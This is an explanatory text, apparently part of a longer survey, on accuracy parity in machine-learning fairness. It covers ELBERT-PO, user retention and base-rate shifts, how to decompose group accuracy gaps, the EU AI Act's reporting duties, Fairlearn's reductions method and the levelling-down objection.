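The training method, ELBERT-PO (short for Equal Long-term Benefit Rate Policy Optimization), maximises the expected total reward minus α times the squared bias, where α sets how much fairness counts. It is a modification of PPO, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that it does better than the policy's average action in the same state. ELBERT-PO replaces the ordinary advantage A with

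A_fair = A − α Σ h_g × (A_g^S/D_g − S_g A_g^D/D_g²).

The sum runs over the groups. A_g^S and A_g^D are an action's advantages for group g's future supply and demand, and the expression in brackets again comes from the quotient rule. The factor h_g is the rate at which the squared bias grows as group g's benefit rate rises. With two groups, it is twice the difference between the group's own rate and the other's. It is positive for the group that is ahead and negative for the group behind, so an action loses advantage if it would push the leading group further ahead and gains advantage if it would help the other group. The algorithm runs the current policy in a simulator, totals each group's supply and demand, estimates the advantages with neural networks, updates the policy and repeats.

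For accuracy parity, the formula can become much simpler. Demand is the number of members who arrive, so if decisions do not affect who arrives, D_g is the same under every policy. Then ∇D is zero and the second term disappears, leaving

∇(S/D) = ∇S/D.

The benefit rate is now a sum over time divided by a constant, so ordinary constrained reinforcement learning methods can handle it. The divisor is constant in Xu and colleagues' lending simulation because each applicant's group is picked at random, with equal chances, regardless of the bank's past decisions. Decisions can still change future supply, for example by changing who will be able to repay, but the quotient rule isn't needed.

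### The three experiments

Xu and colleagues tested ELBERT-PO in three simulations against three other versions of PPO. G-PPO ignores fairness, R-PPO subtracts a penalty for past bias from the reward, and A-PPO penalises the bias expected at the next step.

In the lending simulation, applicants arrive one at a time, and the bank sees each applicant's group and credit score. One group starts with lower scores on average. When a borrower repays, scores in that borrower's group rise. Fairness was measured by equal opportunity, with counts pooled over time. ELBERT-PO reached a bias of 0.02 while still earning a high reward. Its bias was 87.5% lower than G-PPO's (which implies about 0.16 for G-PPO) and more than 75% lower than that of the other two methods.

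The second simulation models the epidemic mentioned earlier and compares groups by vaccinations per new infection. The system can vaccinate at most one person per step. ELBERT-PO had a bias of 0.01 and kept as many people healthy as G-PPO did. R-PPO matched that bias but earned a much lower reward.

In the third environment, the system divides 30 units of attention among five sites where incidents occur at different rates. Incidents become rarer at a site that receives attention and more common at one that receives none. Supply is the number of incidents discovered, and demand is the total number of incidents. ELBERT-PO had the lowest bias and the highest reward. It reduced bias largely by changing demand, with more incidents at the best-covered site and fewer at the worst-covered one.

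The second and third results come from simulations that Xu and colleagues had made harder. In the original epidemic simulation, all three methods that considered fairness had almost the same low bias. In the original attention simulation, even G-PPO had a bias of only about 0.05. The method's advantage therefore depends on the setting. The lending result is the best evidence of that advantage because the lending simulation was not altered in the same way.

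None of the three experiments used accuracy parity, so they do not show how well ELBERT-PO would equalise accuracy. The later test by Valdrighi and colleagues did not settle this, because they withheld some outcomes from the algorithm.

### When people leave

Outside a simulation with random arrivals, people often stop using a service that works badly for them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this with the equation

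members next round = members now × retention rate + new members.

If the rates of joining and leaving stay constant, the group's size settles at the number of people who join each round divided by the share of members who leave. Suppose 1,000 people join each round and the retention rate equals the group's accuracy, so that every error drives one person away. A group with 90% accuracy then settles at 10,000 members, and one with 80% accuracy settles at half that, 5,000.

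The effect can reinforce itself when a developer retrains the system on its current users, because minimising the average error favours the larger group. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that each started with 1,000 members and gained 1,000 per round. One simple classifier worked well for both, but the best classifier for either group alone was right about the other only half the time. Accuracy was high and similar for both groups at first. Chance then made one group slightly smaller, and retraining shifted the classifier towards the larger one. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. In their illustration, that group had almost vanished from the data after 500 rounds.

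Hashimoto and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to copy tweets with the help of an autocomplete system, then say whether they would keep using it. Some tweets were in African-American English and others in Standard American English. The researchers compared ordinary training with a method that gives extra weight to the examples a system handles worst. For the African-American English tweets, the second method raised retention from 0.7 to 0.85, which would double the group's eventual size by the equation above. But the workers only stated an intention after a short task, and the researchers simulated what would follow. The workers' comments also suggested that they cared more about whether the system could complete slang than common words, so retention did not follow the model's measured error exactly.

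If errors drive people away, accuracy parity has an advantage over other criteria. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) use the same equation for a system that minimises total error under a fairness constraint. They prove that with a single cut-off for everyone, demographic parity or equal opportunity, a group whose share of the users starts to fall can keep losing share. Requiring equal error rates prevents this, because the same fraction of each group then leaves, and the groups' sizes settle in the same ratio as their arrivals. In simulations with the other three constraints, one group came to dominate even in cases where more people were joining the other group.

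The result assumes that both groups react to errors in the same way. If one group has a good alternative service and the other does not, they will leave at different rates even if accuracy is equal. The result also assumes that people leave because of errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that loan applicants may leave because they are refused, correctly or not, and recommend a criterion that equalises whatever drives people away.

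The lender in the running example satisfies accuracy parity because its decisions are 80% accurate in both groups, but it refuses 30% of group A and 70% of group B. Suppose refused applicants never return, everyone else applies again the next month, and 30 new people from each group apply every month. If the refusal rates and accuracies stay the same, group A remains at 100 applicants while group B falls towards 43, even though the accuracy gap is zero throughout.

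Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, found a similar pattern under equal opportunity. They simulated lending to 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with the men wealthier at the start. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has received more approvals. A lender trained with a penalty for differences in true positive rates soon met its target, and the gap in approval rates fell to 0.01. But the share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at about 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%, while the share of men kept rising. The loss of applicants follows partly from the assumption that approvals encourage applications. But men and women in the simulation responded to approvals in the same way, so the difference between them came from their starting wealth and the lender's decisions.

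Departures can also make accuracy look better than it is. If a system is always right about 60 members of a group and always wrong about the other 40, its accuracy is 60%. Once those 40 leave, it is 100%, although the system has not improved for anybody. Pooling the periods can also hide a decline. Suppose a group has 1,000 members in the first month, 500 in the second and 100 in the third, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%. The pooled accuracy is 85%, because most of the predictions date from before the decline. An auditor should therefore publish each period's group sizes and accuracies beside the pooled ratio and, where possible, find out what happened to the people who left.

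### When base rates change

Accuracy can also change when the same people stay and the system works as before. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study cases where the base rate changes within a group but people with a given outcome look the same to the system as before. A disease might become more common in one district, for example, while its symptoms stay the same. The true and false positive rates then don't change, so a system that satisfied equalised odds before the shift still does, but it may no longer satisfy demographic parity or predictive parity.

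Asiaee and Aryan do not discuss accuracy parity, but accuracy is an average of the TPR and TNR weighted by the base rate, so it can drift too. When a group's base rate p changes, its accuracy changes by

(change in p) × (TPR − TNR).

The lender from the earlier comparison has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70% in both groups C and D. With base rates of 50% in group C and 20% in group D, its accuracies are 80% and 74%. If a factory closes and group C's repayment rate falls to 30%, accuracy for group C falls to 76%. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 2, even though the lender's TPR and TNR haven't changed in either group.

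A system can lose accuracy parity even if the base rates of both groups change by the same amount. For example, a lender might have an accuracy of 80% in both group A and group B, each with a repayment rate of 50%, but a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 60% in group A, and a TPR of 60% and a TNR of 100% in group B. If the repayment rate falls to 40% in both groups, accuracy becomes 76% for group A and 84% for group B, because the lender was already worse at recognising defaulters in group A and there are now more of them. Parity holds after a shift only if (change in p) × (TPR − TNR) is the same in both groups. This is guaranteed for every possible shift only if the TPR equals the TNR within each group.

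A lender's own decisions can cause such shifts. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) models lending in which a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default. It requires the groups' average scores to end up close together and calculates how much profit the lender loses as a result. If there is only one round of lending, the lender can lose almost all its profit, even when the groups start with nearly identical scores. Over many rounds, the lender can close the difference at a low cost by lending early to people whose scores are likely to improve, including some whose loans lose money at first. If the groups' repayment rates converged as a result, their accuracies would also converge under any system that satisfies equalised odds.

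The assumption of stable true and false positive rates also gives auditors a way to estimate current accuracy before new outcomes arrive, which for a three-year loan can be a long wait. The share of positive predictions in a group is s = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, so

p = (s − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

If approvals in group C fall from 60% to 48%, and older records give a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, the new base rate is (0.48 − 0.30)/0.60, or 30%, and accuracy is 76%. Asiaee and Aryan prove that estimates of this kind approach the true error rate as the samples grow, provided the assumption holds. It held in their experiments because they created the shifts by changing only the base rates. In practice, approvals might fall because applicants start filling in a form differently, which could also change the TPR and FPR. The auditor would then mistake a fault in the system for a change in the population.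 The estimate therefore needs checking against real outcomes as they come in.

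## Explaining a gap and deciding what to do about it

How to respond to an accuracy gap depends on where it comes from. After checking that the gap is too large to be due to chance, an auditor can calculate how much of it comes from differences in base rates and how much from differences in error rates.

### Splitting the gap into base rates and error rates

Since group accuracy is an average of the TPR and the TNR weighted by the base rate, the gap between groups a and b is the exact sum of three parts:

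accuracy_a − accuracy_b = (p_a − p_b) × (mean TPR − mean TNR) + mean p × (TPR_a − TPR_b) + (1 − mean p) × (TNR_a − TNR_b).

Each mean is the simple average of the two groups' figures, regardless of group size. Suppose the lender has a TPR of 90% in group C and 80% in group D, and a TNR of 70% in both. If the base rate is 50% in group C and 20% in group D, its accuracy is 80% for group C and 72% for group D.

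| Source of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | (0.5 − 0.2) × (0.85 − 0.70) | 4.5 |
| True positive rates | 0.35 × (0.9 − 0.8) | 3.5 |
| True negative rates | 0.65 × (0.7 − 0.7) | 0 |
| Total | | 8 |

If the lender raised its TPR in group D to 90%, accuracy there would rise by only 2 points, because 20 of every 100 applicants in group D would repay. The same 10-point change would raise accuracy by 5 points in group C. The formula's 3.5 points are the average of these two effects, so they don't predict what fixing the TPR would achieve.

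In the Broward County data, COMPAS is 3.2 points more accurate for white defendants than for Black defendants. The higher TNR for white defendants adds 11.7 points to this gap, and the higher TPR for Black defendants subtracts 9.0. Base rates account for less than half a point, though an auditor who saw only the total might blame the groups' different rates of reoffending.

A developer can often change the part of the accuracy gap that comes from base rates by moving the cut-off for a positive prediction. That part is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the mean TPR and the mean TNR, and moving the cut-off changes both means. Gupta and colleagues give an invented example in which 100 of 200 posts about group A are actual positives, compared with 20 of 200 about group B. With a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 70% for both groups, accuracy is 75% for group A and 71% for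 group B, and the whole gap comes from base rates. In a second version, the TNR is 77% for both groups, the TPR is 77% for A and 75% for B, and accuracy is 77% for both.

Gupta and colleagues use the example to support a theorem that equalised odds and accuracy parity can both hold only if base rates are equal or the system predicts at random. But both can also hold when a system's TPR equals its TNR, which is very nearly true of the second version in their own example.

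### Noise, bias and variance

Measuring a lower TPR in one group doesn't reveal its cause. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) trace differences in error rates to three causes, which they call noise, bias and variance. They use "bias" in a narrower, statistical sense than Xu and colleagues, who use it to mean the gap itself.

Suppose 80% of applicants with the same recorded features repay. The best prediction for all of them is repayment, which is wrong for 20%. That 20% is the noise, the error that remains however good the model is, because the people who repay and those who default have the same records. Now suppose the lender trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a different sample of past applicants. If most of the models predict default for these applicants, the method is biased for them, because its usual prediction differs from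 the best one. The variance is the share of models whose prediction differs from the usual one.

If 90% of the models predict repayment and 10% predict default, the bias is zero and the variance is 10%. The expected error is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. This is less than the 30% sum of noise and variance, because a model that doesn't give the best answer is sometimes right by luck. Chen and colleagues make the sum exact by multiplying the noise by a factor, here 0.8, so that 16% + 0% + 10% = 26%. The factor depends on how often the models give the best answer, so the noise term can change when the model does, although Chen and colleagues say that noise cancels when two models are compared. Noise does cancel for squared errors, where the factor is always 1.

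A group's noise, bias and variance are the averages of these terms over its members. The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in the three averages, and each difference suggests a different remedy.

| What differs between the groups | Usual cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The recorded features say less about the outcome in one group | Record more informative features |
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit both groups | Use a more flexible model |
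| Variance | One group has fewer or more varied training records | Collect more records from that group |

The second room in Hedden's thought experiment, where the coins are harder to predict, is a case of pure noise. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise the groups' expected error rates unless it uses new information or performs worse than the best possible model. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) uses the same three terms to analyse image classifiers.

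Variance is the easiest of the three to measure. A developer can retrain the model on resampled data and count how often its predictions change. Noise and bias are harder to separate, since nobody knows the best possible prediction. One approach is to plot each group's error rate against the number of training records, n, and fit a curve of the form

error = α n^(−β) + δ.

The first term shrinks as the data grow. The second, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and it combines noise with any lasting bias.

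For example, suppose the error rate is 10% + 1/√n in group A, which has 10,000 training records, and 12% + 1/√n in group B, which has 400. The error rates are then 11% and 17%. If the developer collected another 9,600 records from group B, its error rate would fall to 13%, and the gap would shrink from 6 points to 2. More data of the same kind from group B could not close the remaining gap. In practice, the constant term δ is difficult to estimate because the term that depends on n often dominates at the sample sizes people have.

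Chen and colleagues tried this on the Adult census data with a random forest that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. It missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, and it wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3% of lower-earning women and 11.1% of lower-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 records to 10,000 reduced the difference in false negative rates by 40%. From their curves, they estimated that unlimited data would leave a difference of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. The difference in false positive rates was already about 8 points, so more data of the same kind would hardly affect it.

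Much of the rest of the gap seems to be noise. A method that compares each person with the most similar people in the data estimated the lowest achievable error rate at between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. The recorded features are less informative about men's incomes, partly because more men are near or above the threshold. Chen and colleagues then looked for places where better features might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, compared with 54% and 46% in other occupations. They suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, since "manager" may predict a man's salary better than a woman's.

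Their second study predicted which of 25,879 intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using the notes that staff wrote in the first 48 hours. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, though they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%. A shortage of data can't be the only reason error rates differed. Base rates can't be the only reason either, since Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but had very different error rates. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across five ethnic groups. Some of that range may be due to chance, because the data included only about 570 Asian patients, and fewer still had cancer.

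In a third study, a model predicted readers' ratings from the text of their book reviews. Its mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The fitted curves suggested that collecting more reviews of women's books could close the gap entirely, but no one collected more reviews to test this.

In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that training a separate model for each group raised both groups' error rates, because each model had fewer records to learn from and could not use what the groups had in common.

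### How large a gap is acceptable

There is no standard threshold for an acceptable accuracy gap. If a diagnostic model is 5 percentage points less accurate for one group, it makes 5,000 more wrong diagnoses per 100,000 patients in that group than in the other. How bad that is depends on what a wrong diagnosis does to the patients. How easily the developer could reduce the gap also matters. A 3-point gap that a month of data collection would close is harder to excuse than a 6-point gap that nobody knows how to reduce.

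The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for particular groups in some circumstances, but it sets no limit on the gap. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the current text of the rule on instructions for use. These must state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind that figure, and "when appropriate" its performance for the specific groups on whom organisations will use it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the provider must put in its technical documentation, as far as each item applies to the system. The list includes the following:

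- the degree of accuracy for specific groups, beside the expected overall accuracy
- the metrics the provider used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts
- an explanation of why its performance metrics suit the system.

A provider could satisfy these reporting rules by disclosing a large gap, but it must also look for and correct biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. Grazioso and colleagues confirm that the July 2026 amendments still don't specify a fairness metric for this.

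None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system for years without the documentation a new one would need.

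The same regulation makes some audits easier. An auditor has to know who belongs to each group to calculate group accuracy, but EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data. Grazioso and colleagues note that these include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. A new Article 4a allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It extends this permission from providers of high-risk systems to the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

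Its safeguards bar the organisation from passing the data to other parties, which could keep an outside auditor from checking the results. The organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An organisation that wants to follow group accuracy over several years will have to plan for this deletion.

Discrimination law applies separately from the AI Act. Grazioso and colleagues explain that under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when a practice that seems neutral puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A statistical disparity does not prove indirect discrimination, but it can help establish a presumption of it, and the organisation then has to show that it did not break the law. An accuracy gap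 is rather indirect evidence of disadvantage. If a lender is less accurate for one group because it grants that group more loans that end in default, a court would have to decide whether those applicants are worse off. Separate figures for each kind of error would help more than the overall gap.

### Training a system to narrow the gap

When better data and features are unavailable or not enough, a developer can change the training objective. The Fairlearn library has a "reductions" method, which reduces fair training to a series of ordinary training problems in which some mistakes are weighted more heavily than others. For accuracy parity, it works roughly as follows.

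1. The developer chooses how far any group's error rate may differ from the overall rate.
2. The algorithm trains an ordinary model in which every mistake costs the same.
3. It raises the cost of mistakes in groups with too many errors and lowers it in groups with too few.
4. It trains another model with the new costs, and repeats the last step many times.
5. It combines the models. For each new person, it picks one of them at random, with probabilities chosen so that the mixture meets the limit on the training data.

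In code, the developer chooses an ordinary learning method and a limit:

```python
from fairlearn.reductions import ExponentiatedGradient, ErrorRateParity
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression

model = ExponentiatedGradient(
    LogisticRegression(max_iter=1000),
    constraints=ErrorRateParity(difference_bound=0.01),
)
model.fit(X_train, y_train, sensitive_features=group_train)
predictions = model.predict(X_test)
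```

A limit of 0.01 allows one group's error rate to be one percentage point above the overall rate and another's to be one point below it, so the accuracy gap can reach 2 points. The gap can be larger on new data. Because the final choice is random, two applicants with identical records may get different answers.

The costs show how the method can go wrong. Suppose the training data contain 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, and group B has the higher error rate. The algorithm in effect minimises

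overall error rate + λ × (error rate in B − error rate in A),

where λ is the current penalty on the gap. A mistake about someone in group A adds 1/1,000 to the first term and takes λ/800 from the second. A mistake about someone in group B adds 1/1,000 + λ/200. When λ is 0.2, a mistake in group B costs about 2.7 times as much as one in group A, which pushes the model to serve group B better. When λ reaches 0.8, mistakes in group A cost nothing. Above that, their cost is negative, and the algorithm gains by getting people in group A wrong. This happens when weighting group B more heavily is not enough to close the gap, for instance because the gap is mostly noise.

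Gupta and colleagues take a different approach for their software that detects which groups a social media post is about. They add a penalty directly to the training loss, the quantity that a neural network minimises as it learns. Accuracy itself makes a poor loss, because it changes only when a prediction crosses the cut-off and so gives the network no direction in which to improve. They use cross-entropy instead, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true answer. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 0.92 when it is 40%. The full loss is

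sum of the groups' errors + λ × Σ (error_i − error_j)²,

where each error is a cross-entropy and the second sum runs over every pair of groups. With seven groups there are 21 pairs.

Gupta and colleagues describe this as optimising accuracy parity directly, but equal cross-entropy does not guarantee equal accuracy. If a network always gives the true answer a probability of 60% in one group, its cross-entropy there is 0.51 and its accuracy is 100%. If in another group it gives the true answer a probability of 90% in about 82% of cases and 10% in the rest, its cross-entropy is also 0.51, but its accuracy is only about 82%.

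The experiment also departs from accuracy parity by weighting the two possible answers equally within each group, because posts about most groups are rare. The result corresponds to balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the TNR. This is sensible for the task, because the software in the earlier example, which was 98% accurate for a small group it never detected, would have a balanced accuracy of 50%. Equal balanced accuracy is still a different requirement from accuracy parity, because balanced accuracy does not depend on base rates.

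The data came from a collection of YouTube, Twitter and Reddit posts, each labeled by which of seven racial groups it was about. The researchers trained on about 36,000 posts and compared their loss with ordinary training and with CLA, a loss designed to equalize false negative rates. The table shows balanced accuracy on held-out posts, averaged over five runs.

| Group | Ordinary training | CLA | Loss with accuracy penalty |
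|---|---|---|---|
| Native American | 65.0% | 73.9% | 79.0% |
| Pacific Islander | 67.9% | 74.9% | 78.3% |
| White | 75.0% | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| Asian | 80.3% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Latinx | 81.1% | 81.7% | 83.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 84.9% | 84.6% | 83.4% |
| Black | 86.9% | 85.3% | 83.9% |
| Highest minus lowest | 21.9 points | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |

The gap narrowed mostly because balanced accuracy improved for the lowest-scoring groups. It rose by 14 points for Native Americans and 10 for Pacific Islanders, and fell by 3 points for Black people and 1.5 for Middle Eastern people. The average over the seven groups rose from 77.3% to 82.0%, though training took about a third longer.

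Ordinary accuracy also improved on average. The share of wrong yes-or-no answers over all seven groups fell from 7.65% to 6.85%, while CLA raised it to 12.10%. Gupta and colleagues do not break this figure down by group, so we can't tell from the main results whether the gap in ordinary accuracy narrowed.

A penalty for unequal errors would normally lower overall performance somewhat, since it adds another objective to training. Gupta and colleagues suggest that information about groups helped the network find a better solution than ordinary training had. If so, the gain depended on the ordinary model having room to improve, as it evidently did for the two smallest groups. A developer whose model is already close to the best possible should not expect the same gain.

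### Levelling down

The cheapest way to reach accuracy parity is to make the system worse. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right about 90% of group A and 80% of group B, with 1,000 patients in each. If the hospital reverses a random 12.5% of the predictions for group A, about 112 correct predictions become wrong and 12 or 13 wrong ones become correct. Accuracy in group A falls to

0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.80,

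and the gap disappears. Group A has 100 more wrong diagnoses than before, and group B has exactly as many as it had. Philosophers call this levelling down, and the objection to it, which Derek Parfit made famous, is that a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off cannot be an improvement.

Fairness methods can have an effect similar to flipping predictions at random, which few developers would do on purpose. The reductions method starts to have this effect when the weight it gives to mistakes in the better-served group turns negative. Some methods that adjust a finished model's predictions also use randomness. Chen and colleagues treat this as adding variance to one group to match the other's error, and they call such corrections unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring the severity of an illness.

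One alternative is maximin, which aims to raise the lowest group accuracy and ignores the gap. During training, the developer repeatedly gives more weight to whichever group currently has the lowest accuracy. Maximin gives no reason to make group A worse off unless that helps group B. But it doesn't rule out levelling down either, because the lowest accuracy is 80% both before and after the hospital flips the predictions. To rule it out, the developer needs a further rule that breaks ties in favor of the system with the higher accuracy in the next-lowest group.

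Maximising the lowest group accuracy can also require a large loss in one group for a small gain in another. It would favour a change that raised accuracy from 80% to 81% in group B and cut it from 95% to 82% in group A, even if group A were a hundred times larger. A developer who finds this excessive can set a minimum accuracy for every group and maximise overall accuracy while meeting that minimum, or give extra but limited weight to the group with the lowest accuracy.

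Egalitarians can reply to the levelling-down objection that equality is one good among several, so the hospital's change makes things better in one respect but much worse overall. On that view, nobody should flip the predictions, but the original gap was still regrettable, and it would be worth giving up a little accuracy to reduce it. This position is coherent, though it won't persuade someone who sees no value at all in the flipped predictions.

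A stronger reply is that lowering accuracy for one group can help the other when people compete. Suppose an employer has ten jobs and hires the candidates with the highest estimated chance of success. Ten candidates in each group pass a test, but the test is more accurate for group A, so a pass means a 95% chance of success in group A and 75% in group B. All ten jobs go to group A. If the test were less accurate for group A, so that a pass meant 75% in both groups, the candidates would tie, and a random draw would give about five jobs to each group. Good candidates in group B would benefit, though the employer could expect fewer successful hires. This reply doesn't apply to diagnosis, because a correct result for one patient doesn't make another worse off.

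Another argument for demanding parity is that a company barred from selling its product until the gap closes has a reason to spend money on the group it serves badly. This works only if the company can't comply more easily by making the product less accurate for the group it serves well. A customer or regulator who limits the gap should therefore also require that no group's accuracy fall below what the company has already achieved.

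### Whether fairer predictions lead to fairer decisions

Closing the accuracy gap may not make a decision fairer when the prediction is only one input to it. In *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, Wang and Chen (2026) study an organisation that divides a limited resource according to how much a model predicts each person will benefit. They describe two ways that fixing only one stage can fail, which can be illustrated with invented numbers.

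In the first, the organisation has a fair rule but a poor model. It has 90 units to divide between an advantaged group and a disadvantaged group, and it wants the total benefit to be equal in both. Each unit produces a benefit of 1 in either group, but because of biased historical data, the model predicts 1 for the advantaged group and 0.5 for the disadvantaged one. To equalise the predicted benefits, the organisation gives 30 units to the advantaged group and 60 to the disadvantaged group. The real benefits are 30 and 60, so the organisation has overcompensated the disadvantaged group.

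In the second case, the model is accurate but the rule ignores fairness. A unit produces a benefit of 1.2 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, and the model predicts both figures perfectly. An organisation that maximises total benefit gives all 90 units to the advantaged group and none to the disadvantaged group, even though there is no accuracy gap.

Under some rules, the predictions do not affect the allocation. Wang and Chen use a family of objectives called α-fairness, in which a higher α gives more weight to people with less. With α = 0, the organisation maximises total benefit, as in the second case. With α = 1, it maximises the sum of the logarithms of the benefits. In the two-group example, it then gives each group 45 units whatever the model predicts, so closing the accuracy gap would not change the allocation.

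Wang and Chen propose training the model on three quantities together: its average error, the difference in error between groups, and the "regret", which is how much fairness the final decision loses because the organisation acted on predictions instead of the true benefits. They tested the approach on a health-care allocation problem and on artificial data, and they conclude that training for prediction fairness and decision fairness together is worthwhile. Calculating the regret requires a fairness objective, which the organisation has to choose itself.

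In the loan data of Pichler and colleagues (2025) and the lending simulation of Palit and colleagues (2026), meeting a fairness criterion also did not even out what men and women received. Gupta and colleagues showed that their software detects more evenly which groups a post is about, but they did not test whether a moderation system using it would protect those groups more evenly from hateful posts.
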